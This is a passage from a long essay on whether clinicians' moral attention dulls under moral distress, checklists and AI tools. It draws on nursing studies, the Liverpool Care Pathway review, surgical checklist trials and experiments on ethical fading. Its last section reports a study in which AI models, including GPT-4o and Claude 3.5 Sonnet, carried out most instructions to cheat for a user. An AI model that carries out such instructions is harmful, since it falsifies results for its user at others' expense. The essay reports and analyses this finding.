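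Earlier results conflict too. Ohnishi and colleagues mention a study of Iranian critical care nurses that found no meaningful link. In another study, of doctors in Tehran, the more sensitive doctors felt distress more intensely but less often. Ohnishi and colleagues suggest that doctors who are often distressed may get used to it and become less sensitive, which would be a real decline in moral attention. But perhaps sensitive doctors are distressed less often because they prevent more problems. We can't tell which explanation is right from a survey at a single point in time, because it doesn't show whether the sensitivity or the distress came first.

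### How distress could end in numbness

In *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect*, Epstein and Hamric (2009) model how repeated distress might change people. Distress rises while a bad situation lasts and drops when it ends, but not to zero. They call the remainder "moral residue", the lasting sense that one acted against one's values and that nobody listened. Suppose a nurse's distress climbs to 6 out of 10 while Mr Jones is on her ward, and falls to 1 when he has a stroke and goes to hospital. The next violent patient reminds her how powerless she was, so her distress climbs from 1 to 7, then settles at 2. Epstein and Hamric call this a crescendo because both the peaks and the residue rise over time.

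Eventually she may reach a breaking point. She might object openly, for example by calling for an ethics consultation, or burn out and perhaps leave. Or she might go numb and, as Epstein and Delgado put it, "no longer recognize or engage in" situations that call for moral sensitivity. *A qualitative study on emergency department nurses' experiences of coping* describes "moral numbness" as a dampening of emotional and ethical responsiveness by which nurses protect themselves. A numb nurse might still pick out the neglected patient in a test case and feel nothing about it, so numbness isn't quite the same as failing to notice. But her moral attention would still have declined if she no longer gave the patient's needs due weight.

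Cross-sectional surveys cannot easily test the model because almost any result fits it. If long-serving nurses are more distressed than new ones, their residue could have built up, and if they are less distressed, they could have gone numb or the most distressed could have left. Giannetta and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, 16 of them cross-sectional, and report findings in both directions as well as some that show no difference. *Moral distress and turnover intention in deceased donor organ procurement teams*, a study from Serbia, found a correlation of 0.52 between distress and intending to leave, and describes its findings as consistent with the crescendo effect. They are, but people who have already decided to leave may also take a darker view of their work, and wanting to leave is different from going numb.

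Staff departures make the evidence on numbness harder to interpret. In *Adverse Moral Selection*, Nikolic (2026) hypothesizes that clinicians who feel answerable for what happens to patients accumulate the most moral residue and are therefore most likely to leave or go numb. Under this hypothesis, those who never felt answerable stay, gain seniority and set the standards for everyone else, so a hospital could become less morally sensitive even if no individual changed. Nikolic proposes following clinicians for two to three years to see who leaves and whether the sensitivity of those who remain declines. A study of AI would also need to track departures, because if the nurses who most dislike signing machine-written plans resign, the average sensitivity score may fall even though nobody has become less able to notice moral problems.

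### People who report their own decline

The most direct evidence of dulling comes from people who say it has happened to them. Kim, Oh and Kong (2020), in *Ethical Conflicts Experienced by Nurses in Geriatric Hospitals in South Korea*, interviewed nine nurses. One had been very sad the first time a patient died. After many deaths she worried more about the paperwork, and this frightened her: "How could I call myself a nurse?" The paperwork may have protected her, since task routines can shield nurses from anxiety. She felt less for dying patients and probably gave their deaths less weight, but she still noticed the change in herself. Interviews like these can show that at least partial desensitisation happens, but they are likely to miss the most desensitised people.

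Bentzen, Harsvik and Brinchmann (2013), in *Values That Vanish into Thin Air*, held four focus groups with 20 nurses at a Norwegian hospital. The title comes from a nurse who said that values vanish when the question is whether a patient is breathing. Others described a constant guilty conscience, and some feared becoming indifferent. One couldn't bear to go home knowing that a woman of 50 with lung cancer would spend the night in a corridor. These nurses mostly seem to have kept noticing what their patients needed, and felt guilty because they couldn't provide it. This is classic moral distress, and it is evidence more about acting than about noticing. But the nurse who spoke of vanishing values also said she couldn't quite "manage to see" them at such moments, which sounds like a brief narrowing of attention.

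Nurses from the same hospital's psychiatric wards, by contrast, said they had enough time and discussed whether they were doing the right thing at shift handovers, in team meetings and in the staff room. If moral attention is a skill, these conversations are a way to practise it and get feedback. But only one of the four groups came from psychiatric wards, and managers had picked the participants, so the contrast is only suggestive.

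Doctors in training report something similar. For *Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion* (1994), Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis sent a questionnaire in 1992–93 to all 1,853 third- and fourth-year students at six Pennsylvania medical schools. Of the 665 who replied, 62% believed that at least some of their ethical principles had eroded or disappeared, 58% had done something they believed was unethical, and 67% had felt bad or guilty about something they had done. Among the 61% who had seen colleagues behave in ways they thought unethical, 54% felt like accomplices.

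These students had clearly noticed a great deal, but they thought they had lost their principles, which could mean their standards or their willingness to act on them. They were judging the change from memory, since nobody had measured their principles before they reached the wards. Only 36% of those surveyed replied, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 22%, if none of the others felt any erosion, to about 86%, if all of them did.

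Feudtner and colleagues also found that students who had behaved unethically for fear of a poor evaluation were more likely to report erosion. They describe these students as twice as likely to do so, based on an odds ratio of 2.25, but this overstates the difference because reports of erosion were common. The same ratio could mean, for example, that 73% of these students reported erosion, compared with 55% of the others. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since students whose principles had already weakened may have given in more easily to pressure over grades. Even so, the finding fits the view that institutions shape moral attention, because the students were responding to the people who graded them.

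### A calmer ward

Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system and its nurses become less distressed. Whether managers should be pleased depends on why the distress fell.

Suppose 20 moral problems arise on a ward each month. The nurses notice 80% of them, which is 16, and something prevents them from doing the right thing in half of those, so they have 20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 distressing episodes. If they deal with the other 8 they notice, 12 problems remain that nobody deals with: the 8 distressing ones and the 4 that nobody noticed. With the AI system, the number of distressing episodes falls to 4. The table gives three ways this could happen.

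| Situation | Problems arising | Share noticed | Share of noticed problems that nurses can't act on | Distressing episodes | Problems nobody deals with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 20 | 80% | 50% | 8 | 12 |
| AI removes obstacles | 20 | 80% | 25% | 4 | 8 |
| AI makes nurses notice less | 20 | 40% | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| AI prevents problems | 10 | 80% | 50% | 4 | 6 |

The system could, for example, remove an obstacle by finding a carer to sit with the 84-year-old patient at night so that her husband could sleep. It could also make the nurse notice less by leaving the husband's questions out of its summaries. The nurse would feel equally relieved in both cases, but in the second, more families would go without help. Her distress would also fall if she saw the husband's fear but left it to the system, because she would no longer accept the responsibility that Nathaniel's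 definition requires.

A rise in distress is just as ambiguous. Imagine a tool that flags every frightened relative on a ward where the nurses have no more time than before. The nurses would now notice all 20 problems and be unable to act on 10 of them. Distressing episodes would rise from 8 to 10, while the number of unaddressed problems would fall from 12 to 10. A hospital that judged the tool by staff wellbeing might switch it off.

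To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs a count of moral problems that doesn't depend on what its nurses notice. It could interview patients' families after discharge, or ask outside reviewers to talk to a sample of patients and compare what they find with what the nurses reported. It should also ask nurses what prevents them from acting. Ohnishi and colleagues, who don't discuss AI, similarly conclude that hospitals should help nurses solve ethical problems and avoid "benumbing them".

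### Must nurses remain moral agents?

Ulrich and colleagues argue that AI systems should not replace nurses' moral agency. According to Penn Almanac's *Nurses' Human Moral Agency Irreplaceable in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, they define a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and be held accountable. They think AI systems can't be moral agents because they lack sentience, intentionality and accountability. They want AI to support moral deliberation, nurses to join AI design teams, and hospitals to disclose when AI has written a summary or suggested a treatment.

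This philosophical argument mostly concerns responsibility, so it would still apply if an AI system noticed everything a nurse does. Whether AI systems do notice that much is a separate question, which researchers could test, and the answer may change as the systems improve. *AI Is Changing Nursing Fast*, a news article about the essay, asks whether AI would record that a patient wants a blanket that reminds her of home, or notice her eyes flick away when someone mentions her partner. The argument also doesn't show that nurses who use AI become less able to notice such things themselves. It gives a reason to care if they do, because a nurse can hardly take responsibility for a patient's fear if she never saw it.

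Research on moral distress indirectly supports Ulrich and colleagues, but it also suggests a risk in holding nurses accountable for decisions made with AI. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*, the American Nurses Association holds that AI may assist nurses' judgment but not replace it, and that nurses should be accountable for the outcome. The nurses on Mr Jones's ward were so distressed because they had accountability without power. A nurse who must answer for a discharge plan that she can't easily change is in much the same position, and the crescendo model predicts that she may eventually stop caring what the plan leaves out. Giving nurses a part in designing these systems would help somewhat. They may also need the courage to challenge a system's advice, which few papers discuss, according to *From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported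 Nursing Education*. But the nurses on Mr Jones's ward had already complained repeatedly and nobody acted, so a hospital that wants nurses to remain moral agents also has to let them rewrite or reject a plan, and give them the time to do it.

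## Do checklists and care protocols narrow what clinicians notice?

Long before software could draft a care plan, hospitals used task lists, standard forms and protocols to limit nurses' freedom to change one. Protocols set out the steps of care for a particular kind of patient. These tools are probably the closest well-documented precedent for AI systems that do part of a clinician's thinking, and their record is mixed. One may have led staff to stop looking closely at dying patients, and another may have saved lives in operating theatres.

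### Task lists in a London hospital

The matron of a London teaching hospital asked a team that included the psychoanalyst Isabel Menzies Lyth to help find a better way to assign student nurses to wards. Menzies Lyth (1961), in *Nurses Under Stress*, summarised the resulting study, which she had published the year before. The students felt worried, guilty and ashamed. Many gave up their training, and many took short spells of sick leave. Menzies Lyth thought the strain of nursing the sick and dying only partly explained their stress. She argued that the hospital had developed ways of working that shielded nurses from anxiety, although nobody had chosen them for that purpose.

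One was the task list, which had each student do a few tasks for many patients instead of caring fully for a few. A typical ward had eight to ten students and two qualified nurses for about thirty patients, so a student rarely got to know any of them. Students called patients by their bed numbers or illnesses, even though senior nurses taught them not to. The hospital also kept moving students from ward to ward, and they learned not to become attached to people they would soon have to leave. The lists set the order and timing of tasks so exactly that a student couldn't skip a less important one when the ward was busy. Nurses checked and rechecked the decisions they did have to make, even trivial ones, and tended to pass responsibility up to their seniors.

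Menzies Lyth thought this gave nurses some relief at the time but left them more anxious in the long run. Students who made few decisions had little chance to learn from the results, so they lacked confidence when they couldn't avoid one. Vallor made a similar argument about lost practice half a century later, though no machines were involved here. The word "responsible" normally describes someone who uses discretion well, but on these wards it described a student who faithfully carried out her prescribed tasks. The better students suffered most, and a significant number of them left.

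The patients became less distinct too, and nurses treated them as interchangeable. This had a good side, because it meant that everyone should receive the same careful nursing, but it also meant that a patient's personality shouldn't matter much. A student who sees the man in bed 12 for two minutes each morning is unlikely to realise that he has become unusually quiet.

However, Menzies Lyth didn't test what nurses noticed, and her evidence is mostly about how they made decisions and took responsibility. She found that nurses still cared deeply about their patients and grieved when patients died. Her explanation is a psychoanalytic reading of one hospital. Cooper (2010), in *Legend, myth and idea. On the fate of a great paper*, admires the study but warns that people cite it so often that it risks becoming a legend. Menzies Lyth's study is better as a source of hypotheses than as proof that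 task lists narrow attention.

### How the Liverpool Care Pathway worked

The Liverpool Care Pathway was designed to make hospital staff pay more attention to dying patients. The Royal Liverpool University Hospital and the Marie Curie Hospice in Liverpool developed it in the 1990s for people with terminal cancer. Many hospices cared for the dying very well, but about half of all deaths in Britain happened in hospitals, where care was often poor. The pathway was meant to bring hospice standards to hospitals, nursing homes and people's own homes.

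*More Care, Less Pathway* (2013), the report of the independent review of the Liverpool Care Pathway, describes how the pathway should have worked. A team of doctors and nurses first had to agree that the patient would probably die within hours or, at most, two or three days. They then filled in a form that replaced the ordinary medical notes. The form reminded them to reconsider tests and treatments that might do more harm than good, to explain the plan to the family, to consider the patient's spiritual needs, and to help her drink for as long as she could. Nurses had to reassess her need for medication every four hours, and the team had to review her case at least every three days. Staff could record changes to the plan in a section at the back of the form. If she improved, she went back to ordinary treatment.

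When staff used the form this way, it kept bringing them back to the bedside. Many families told the review panel about good deaths. One man said that nursing-home staff had looked in on his father every hour, even though the family was there the whole time.

### What families told the review

After alarming stories in the press, the government asked Julia Neuberger, a rabbi and member of the House of Lords, to lead the review. Her panel received 483 submissions from the public, 91 from health and care professionals and 36 from organisations, and met 113 members of the public. Families repeatedly told the panel that proper assessments had stopped once a patient was on the pathway. Some staff seemed to treat the form as a list of instructions whose next step was to stop food and drink and start a syringe driver, a small pump that delivers drugs under the skin. Many hospital patients apparently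 got morphine this way whether or not they were in pain. A consultant described a surgical professor who tended to end discussions with "this patient is unfit for surgery, so LCP."

The panel's account of thirst shows how such a routine could hide a patient's needs. Dehydration can make a dying patient agitated and confused. If a nurse looks for the cause and gives fluids, the patient may become calmer. But a nurse who sees only agitation may give a sedative, which dehydrates the patient further by making her too drowsy to drink. Some relatives saw patients sucking water from the sponges that staff had supplied to moisten their mouths. Others secretly gave patients drinks when the nurses left the room.

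These relatives had noticed the thirst, but they could see only that nobody offered a drink, so it is less clear whether the nurses had noticed it too. A nurse might have missed it because she had stopped looking. Or she might have seen it and believed that the pathway forbade a drink, which would be a failure of judgment. Or she might have thought the rule was wrong and followed it anyway, in which case she may well have felt moral distress.

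The evidence has other limits. People with complaints were probably more likely to write in, and the Independent Review acknowledges that it couldn't be sure about individual cases without the clinical details. Relatives may also have mistaken good care for neglect, for example when nurses stop taking a dying patient's blood pressure because the reading no longer helps her. The pathway had also been in use for nearly ten years without an independent, prospective test. So nobody knows how often these failures happened, or whether they were more common than among similar patients not on the pathway.

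### Was the form at fault?

The review panel was a little more critical of the Liverpool care pathway itself than the BMJ's *Liverpool care pathway is scrapped after review* suggests. The article says the panel made few direct criticisms of the pathway apart from its name. But the panel also found the form complicated, unclear about which decisions needed the patient's consent, and not helpful enough to non-specialists trying to judge whether someone was dying. It thought the wording should have made support with food and drink the default. Some staff didn't realise the form replaced their usual notes and thought they had to fill in both.

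Other faults had little to do with the wording. One hospital trust introduced new doctors to the pathway in an optional hour-long lecture, and the most junior doctor sometimes had to fill in the form at three in the morning. Hospitals were running at about 90% of capacity instead of the recommended 85%, and most specialist palliative care teams worked only office hours. Some local schemes also paid hospitals according to the percentage of dying patients they put on the pathway. The panel thought this might well have encouraged box-ticking. Such payments could also lead to what Nguyen calls value capture, because patients on a pathway are much easier to count than good deaths.

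Hospices provide the best evidence that the form by itself didn't narrow attention. They had more staff per patient and more expertise, and commonly used the same pathway as a set of reminders. About 10% of patients briefly seem to be dying and then rally, and hospice staff often took such patients off the pathway. The comparison is imperfect because more hospice patients had cancer, which makes death easier to predict. But it suggests that skilled staff with enough time could use the form and still watch the patient.

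That doesn't fully excuse the designers, because they intended the pathway for staff without expertise in palliative care. Such staff have the most to gain from reminders, but they are also the least able to tell when a reminder doesn't fit the patient. If the pathway works well only when experts use it, its design is at least partly to blame.

### What replaced the pathway

The government accepted the panel's recommendation to phase out the pathway by July 2014. The Leadership Alliance for the Care of Dying People, a coalition of 21 national organisations, then published the pathway's replacement, *One chance to get it right* (2014). Its five priorities are for staff to recognise and say clearly that a person may soon die, communicate sensitively, involve the patient and family in decisions, find out what the family needs, and agree an individual plan of care that covers food and drink.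 The alliance rejected generic protocols because some hospitals had given standard treatment whether or not it was right for the patient.

But its companion booklet, *Priorities of Care for the Dying Person* (2014), still includes reminders for staff in the form of "prompts for practice". Before that, NHS England's *Guidance for doctors and nurses caring for people in the last days* (2013) had told staff who were using the pathway properly not to stop abruptly. The reform therefore mainly removed the standard plan. A badly run hospital could still treat the five priorities as a checklist, and a new document doesn't solve a shortage of palliative care nurses at weekends.

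### The case for checklists

Experts forget routine steps, especially when tired or interrupted. Peter Pronovost, an American intensive care doctor, ran a programme to prevent infections from catheters in large veins, and a checklist was a prominent part of it. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes results showing that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

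Checklists could also help moral attention. A surgeon who doesn't have to remember the antibiotics may have more attention for a frightened patient. A list also applies to every patient, including those whom staff dislike or tend to overlook, which is a benefit of the uniformity that Menzies Lyth described.

The best-known example is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are technical, such as counting the sponges, and others get people talking. For example, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes any difficult steps ahead.

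*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a surgical checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% (roughly 56 deaths to 32), and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, though people often call it a trial, so other changes during the same period could explain part of the improvement.

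Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the province-wide adoption of surgical checklists. They asked hospitals when they had started using checklists and compared administrative records from the three months before and after. They found no significant improvement in deaths or complications.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
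|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations | 3,733 before and 3,955 after | More than 100,000 in each period |
| Introduction of the checklist | Local leaders, training and feedback on known weaknesses | Provincial policy |
| Source of the results | Data collectors and surgical teams | Administrative records |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

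### Why the results differ

The Ontario study was large enough to detect a fall in deaths of nearly half, like the one in the earlier study of eight hospitals, but it could have missed a real reduction of around a tenth. With about 100,000 operations in each period, chance alone could easily move a death rate of 0.7% by about 0.07 percentage points, and the observed fall was 0.06 points.

Part of the difference may come from the hospitals' starting death rates. Haynes and colleagues found the largest drop in deaths in the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance. Ontario's hospitals began at 0.71% and had less room to improve. Starting rates don't explain everything, because complications in the richer countries' hospitals also fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Administrative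 records also probably miss some complications that a trained data collector would find.

The hospitals may also have used the checklist differently. In the earlier study, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its managers, and the researchers visited every site. In Ontario, hospitals reported their own compliance. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted those reports, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). In a response published by Longwoods, other critics said they were troubled by the Ontario study's methods. Two of them had taken part in the earlier study, so they knew the checklist well but also had a stake in it.

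The list may work mainly by making people talk to each other. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the original results came from the checklist itself or from the change in culture that came with it. One reason to suspect the culture is that deaths fell even though many teams still missed basic steps. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose only from 34% to 57%. If the benefit comes mainly from conversation, an order to tick boxes would achieve little, which would fit the Ontario result. But this explanation also lets supporters of checklists blame any failure on poor use, as defenders of the Liverpool pathway did, unless researchers observe how teams use the list before they know how the patients fared.

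Both surgical studies measured deaths and complications, not moral attention. One of the checklist's 19 items does concern a moral matter, since it requires the team to confirm that the patient has consented. But a team can correctly confirm consent for a patient who signed the form without understanding it, and if he recovers well, his case counts as a success in both studies.

### Prompting someone to look, or looking in her place

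A checklist can prompt clinicians to look or become a substitute for looking, depending on both the item and how they use it. Suppose an item on a form reads, "What is the patient most worried about?" A nurse who takes the question seriously has to talk to the patient, and she may notice other things while she is there, such as an untouched lunch. If the item instead reads "Psychological needs addressed: yes/no", she can tick it at her desk. But a rushed nurse can answer the open question with "nothing" without asking the patient, and a careful nurse may treat the tick-box as a reason to go and see the patient.

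A checklist can do harm even when every item on it is correct, if staff complete it instead of paying attention to the patient. The completed form gives everyone the impression that somebody has considered her, so nobody has a reason to look further, even though her actual problem may not be on the list. Neuberger's panel heard that staff had sometimes taken a family's agreement not to attempt resuscitation as agreement to start the pathway, instead of discussing the pathway separately.

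Researchers could test whether checklists narrow what nurses notice by giving them realistic cases that each contain two moral problems, only one of which is on the checklist. Half the nurses would use the checklist and half would work without it. The checklist should help nurses find the listed problem whether it prompts them to look for others or replaces their own looking. Compared with nurses working without it, those using it should find the unlisted problem at least as often if it prompts them to look, and less often if it replaces looking. The test should also include cases with no moral problem, to catch false alarms.

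### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of this applies to AI systems. When an AI system drafts a discharge plan, accepting it is the obvious next step, and a junior doctor at three in the morning can do so without going to the bedside. A hospital can reward wards for the number of plans they complete. Hospitals that buy AI systems because of good results at a few well-supported pilot sites may be as disappointed as Ontario was.

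A paper checklist is the same for every patient and anyone can read it, so Neuberger's panel could compare the latest version of the Liverpool document with the previous one and criticise its wording on fluids. An AI system writes something different about each patient, and its supplier may update it at any time, so no single document shows what it tends to leave out. To find out, a hospital would have to compare many of its drafts with the patients' records, and preferably with what the patients said.

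Gaps are also easier to see on a form. The panel saw pathway forms on which staff had left the sections about relatives blank. Anyone who picked up one of these forms could see that perhaps nobody had spoken to the family. An AI draft may have no blank space. If the record doesn't mention the frightened husband of the woman with the broken hip, the plan can omit him and still seem complete.

On the other hand, an AI system can adapt to the patient, while a fixed list can't cover needs that its designers didn't foresee. A checklist might include the item "carer at home", and the nurse would tick it because the husband will be there. An AI system that read the night staff's notes could point out, without being asked, that he had hardly slept for a week. It could explain why this matters, and the nurse could question the explanation. Before showing her anything, it could also ask what she had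 noticed, which might make her more aware of ethical problems.

This ability creates a risk that paper checklists don't. A nurse knows that a checklist hasn't observed the patient, so she infers nothing about the husband if it doesn't mention him. But if an AI system has pointed out ten frightened relatives and raises no concern about the eleventh, she may reasonably conclude that he is fine. The more reliable the system has been, the more reasonable this conclusion is, and the less likely she is to check. Because the system has no list, researchers couldn't measure this effect simply by planting a problem that isn't on it. They would have to record which problems the system raised in each case, then count how many of the others the nurses found themselves.

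## Do people fail to see the moral issue, or avoid it?

A nurse who assumes that the AI system would have flagged a frightened husband may have no idea that he needs help. Or she may suspect it and prefer not to check, because if she finds him in tears she will have to stay late. Either way, she signs the plan and goes home. Psychologists call it *ethical fading* when a decision-maker stops seeing the moral side of a decision. Economists who study people's reluctance to check speak of *moral wiggle room*. Unlike fading, this avoidance starts with some awareness, because people have to suspect something before they can avoid it.

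### How the moral side of a decision fades

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argue in *Ethical Fading* that self-deception lets people act selfishly and still believe they have kept to their principles. In their words, "the moral colors of an ethical decision fade into bleached hues" (quoted in Prindle Institute, 2017).

Tenbrunsel and Messick name four things that make this easier, all of which could affect a ward manager who badly needs beds. The first is euphemism. She might call sending patients home early "improving flow". Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading* gives a similar example, in which people who pay bribes talk about "greasing the wheels". The second is gradual slippage. She might send patients home a few hours early at first, then a day, then two, and each step looks much like the one before.

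The third is error about causation. When a patient falls at home, the manager blames the family, or the software that predicted the patient was ready. People seem to disown things more readily when they feel bad about themselves. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes an experiment in which this feeling made participants more likely to believe that a voice they heard wasn't their own. The fourth is the limits of one's own viewpoint. The manager knows exactly how a full ward affects her, but can only guess what the patient's first night at home is like.

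Tenbrunsel and Messick think ordinary ethics training achieves little because it ignores these influences. A course can teach the manager to reason well about early discharge, but that won't help if she thinks she is only improving flow.

Their theory is ambiguous about whether people fail to see the moral issue or avoid it. Self-deception suggests that the manager has a motive for not seeing, and perhaps some inkling of what she would see. In later work, fading sounds more innocent. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, describe people who simply don't recognise that a situation has an ethical side, because something else about it has their attention.

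Rees and colleagues also suggest that the fading happens during a negotiation, when people think about what works. Beforehand, people think about their values and predict that they will behave well. Afterwards, they think about their values again and remember having behaved better than they did. If this is right, interviews before and after a decision would both miss the fading, which is another reason to distrust self-reports of moral attention.

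### A fine that made people cooperate less

The best-known experiments on fading predate the term. In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked participants to play managers in a polluting industry. The firms had agreed to run expensive equipment to clean their factories' emissions, and each manager decided how far to comply. Any one firm could save money by cheating, but all the firms would do better if they all complied. Some participants were told that violators risked a small fine, while others faced no fine.

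In two studies, participants cooperated less when they faced a small fine than when they faced none. In the second, those who faced a fine were also more likely to see their choice as a business decision than an ethical one. According to City Ethics, the researchers later explained that these participants seemed to ask themselves how likely they were to get caught and what it would cost.

Some invented figures show why asking whether cheating pays leads to more pollution. If running the equipment costs a firm $1,000 a week, and inspectors catch one violator in 20 and fine it $2,000, the average cost of cheating is only $100. A manager who asks whether cheating pays will cheat, while one who asks whether it is right to break the agreement may never do this sum. If the government raises the fine to $30,000, the average cost of cheating rises to $1,500 and both managers comply, but the first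 still sees a business decision. Penalties can therefore restore good behaviour without restoring moral attention. Similarly, if a hospital penalised nurses for neglecting patients' relatives, the nurses might visit relatives more often without becoming more attentive to their needs.

The researchers decided who faced a fine, so the fine probably did change how participants saw the decision. It is less certain that this change caused the fall in cooperation. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* reviews a rival explanation, that penalties undermine people's trust in one another's motives. A manager might conclude that the other firms would cheat if they could, and cheat too, while knowing it was wrong. City Ethics mentions another possibility, that people resent being controlled and try to regain their freedom. Anyone who has decided to pollute also has a reason to call it a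 business decision. Still, these experiments are unusual because they asked participants how they saw the decision as well as recording what they did.

### Few studies ask what people saw

Most of the other evidence for fading is indirect. Rees and colleagues reinterpret earlier findings, such as one that negotiators misrepresented information more often when they could win $100 than when they could win $1. They suggest that the larger prize drew people's attention to themselves and away from the ethics of lying. But people may also have lied more because they wanted the larger prize. Rees and colleagues present their account as a proposal that still needs confirmation.

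Some results fit fading better than ordinary greed. In a study by Kern and Chugh, negotiators who stood to lose were more likely to lie and gather inside information than those who stood to gain, but only under time pressure. If the negotiators facing a loss had cheated after weighing the costs and benefits, more time shouldn't have stopped them. In other experiments, people were less generous in a game called "Wall Street" than in one with identical payoffs called "community".

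Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, think people begin by asking, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" This could explain why a game's name affects how people play, since the name helps them decide what sort of situation they are in. But the name also affects what players expect from one another, so a player in the Wall Street game may see the moral issue clearly and still keep her money because she expects the other player to do the same.

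Rees and colleagues also cite work by the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino. Journals have retracted several papers she co-wrote, after questions about their data. Bazerman co-wrote one of these, a 2012 paper on signing honesty pledges. The retractions don't affect the 1999 experiments on fines, and Gino wasn't an author of any of the AI experiments discussed below. But Rees and colleagues rely largely on her work with Lamar Pierce when they argue that people who feel unfairly treated lose sight of the ethics of their own behaviour. Retracting one paper doesn't show that another is wrong, but that argument needs support from independent data.

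Gino also co-wrote the source for an exercise that comes close to testing what people notice. Participants recommend one of four investment funds to a client. Most choose the one with excellent, remarkably steady returns, which are modelled on those of a fund that fed money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. They miss a warning sign that nobody has pointed out. But they may miss it because they don't know enough about finance to see that such steady returns are practically impossible, not because they lack moral attention.

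### Looking away

Rees and colleagues illustrate fading with a trader who recalled that people in the business knew Madoff's returns were statistically impossible and wondered how he did it. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," the trader said. This seems a poor example of failing to see, because the traders had noticed that something was wrong and stopped wondering before they found out what it was.

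The economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang named this kind of behaviour in their 2007 paper *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. In the standard game, which *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* also uses, a player can find out for free how her choice affects someone else before she makes it. For example, option A might pay her $6 and option B $5. The other player might get $1 from A and $5 from B, or the reverse, and she can click a button to see which. If she clicks, she may learn that her extra dollar would cost the other player $4. If she doesn't, she can take the $6 and tell herself that it may have been best for both of them.

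Many people don't click to find out the consequences, and people behave more selfishly in this game than when they know the consequences from the start. This suggests that some people who share fairly when they have no excuse mainly want to avoid looking unfair to themselves or others, and don't care much about fairness itself.

A player who avoids the button must at least partly see the moral issue, because otherwise she would have nothing to avoid. Some players probably don't click because they are lazy or don't care, so not clicking doesn't prove avoidance. But failing to see the issue and avoiding it call for different remedies. A reminder helps someone who hasn't thought about the other player, while someone who is avoiding the answer already has the issue in mind and is more likely to change if she has to look.

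Delegation also creates moral wiggle room. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, give the example of an Airbnb host. The host would probably never conspire with the neighbours to raise rents, but may happily use a pricing algorithm that has the same effect, perhaps even after reading about the risk in a newspaper.

### Cheating with a dial

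In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report for themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

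| Method of reporting | What participants did | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting for themselves | Entered each result | 95% |
| Rules | Stated what the machine should report for each number from 1 to 6 | 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports to train the machine | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

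The odds of honesty were about 13 times higher among people who reported for themselves or wrote rules than among people who used examples or the dial. In Study 2, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by "plausible deniability". Someone who writes a rule to report every 2 as a 6 has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out how to get it. One of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan, uses the phrase "moral wiggle room" for this in an interview, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*

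This explanation fits the difference between the rules and the dial, but it doesn't explain why only 75% of people who wrote rules were honest, compared with 95% of those who reported for themselves. A written rule offers no deniability, and the researchers hadn't expected this result. Perhaps it was enough that the machine would do the lying, or perhaps it was easier to decide to cheat once, in a rule, than ten times in a row. Either way, people who wrote a dishonest rule must have known what they were doing, so their cheating isn't evidence of fading.

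The people who used examples probably knew too. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. The dial results are harder to interpret. A participant might have understood that "maximize profit" meant lying and felt relieved not to have to say so. Or the word "profit" might have turned the question into one about money, as the small fine seems to have done, so that she never thought about honesty.

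In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter asked for at least some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked for more of it from the machine. So vague controls may do more to encourage dishonesty than the fact that the agent is a machine. In Study 4, a tax game in which cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

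The agents themselves differed far more. Human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. But the comparison suggests one way delegation could affect whether people notice moral issues over time. A human assistant who refuses to falsify a figure tells her boss that something is wrong with the request, and the boss loses that feedback if he gives the job to a machine that complies.

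### What happens when the dial says "cheating"

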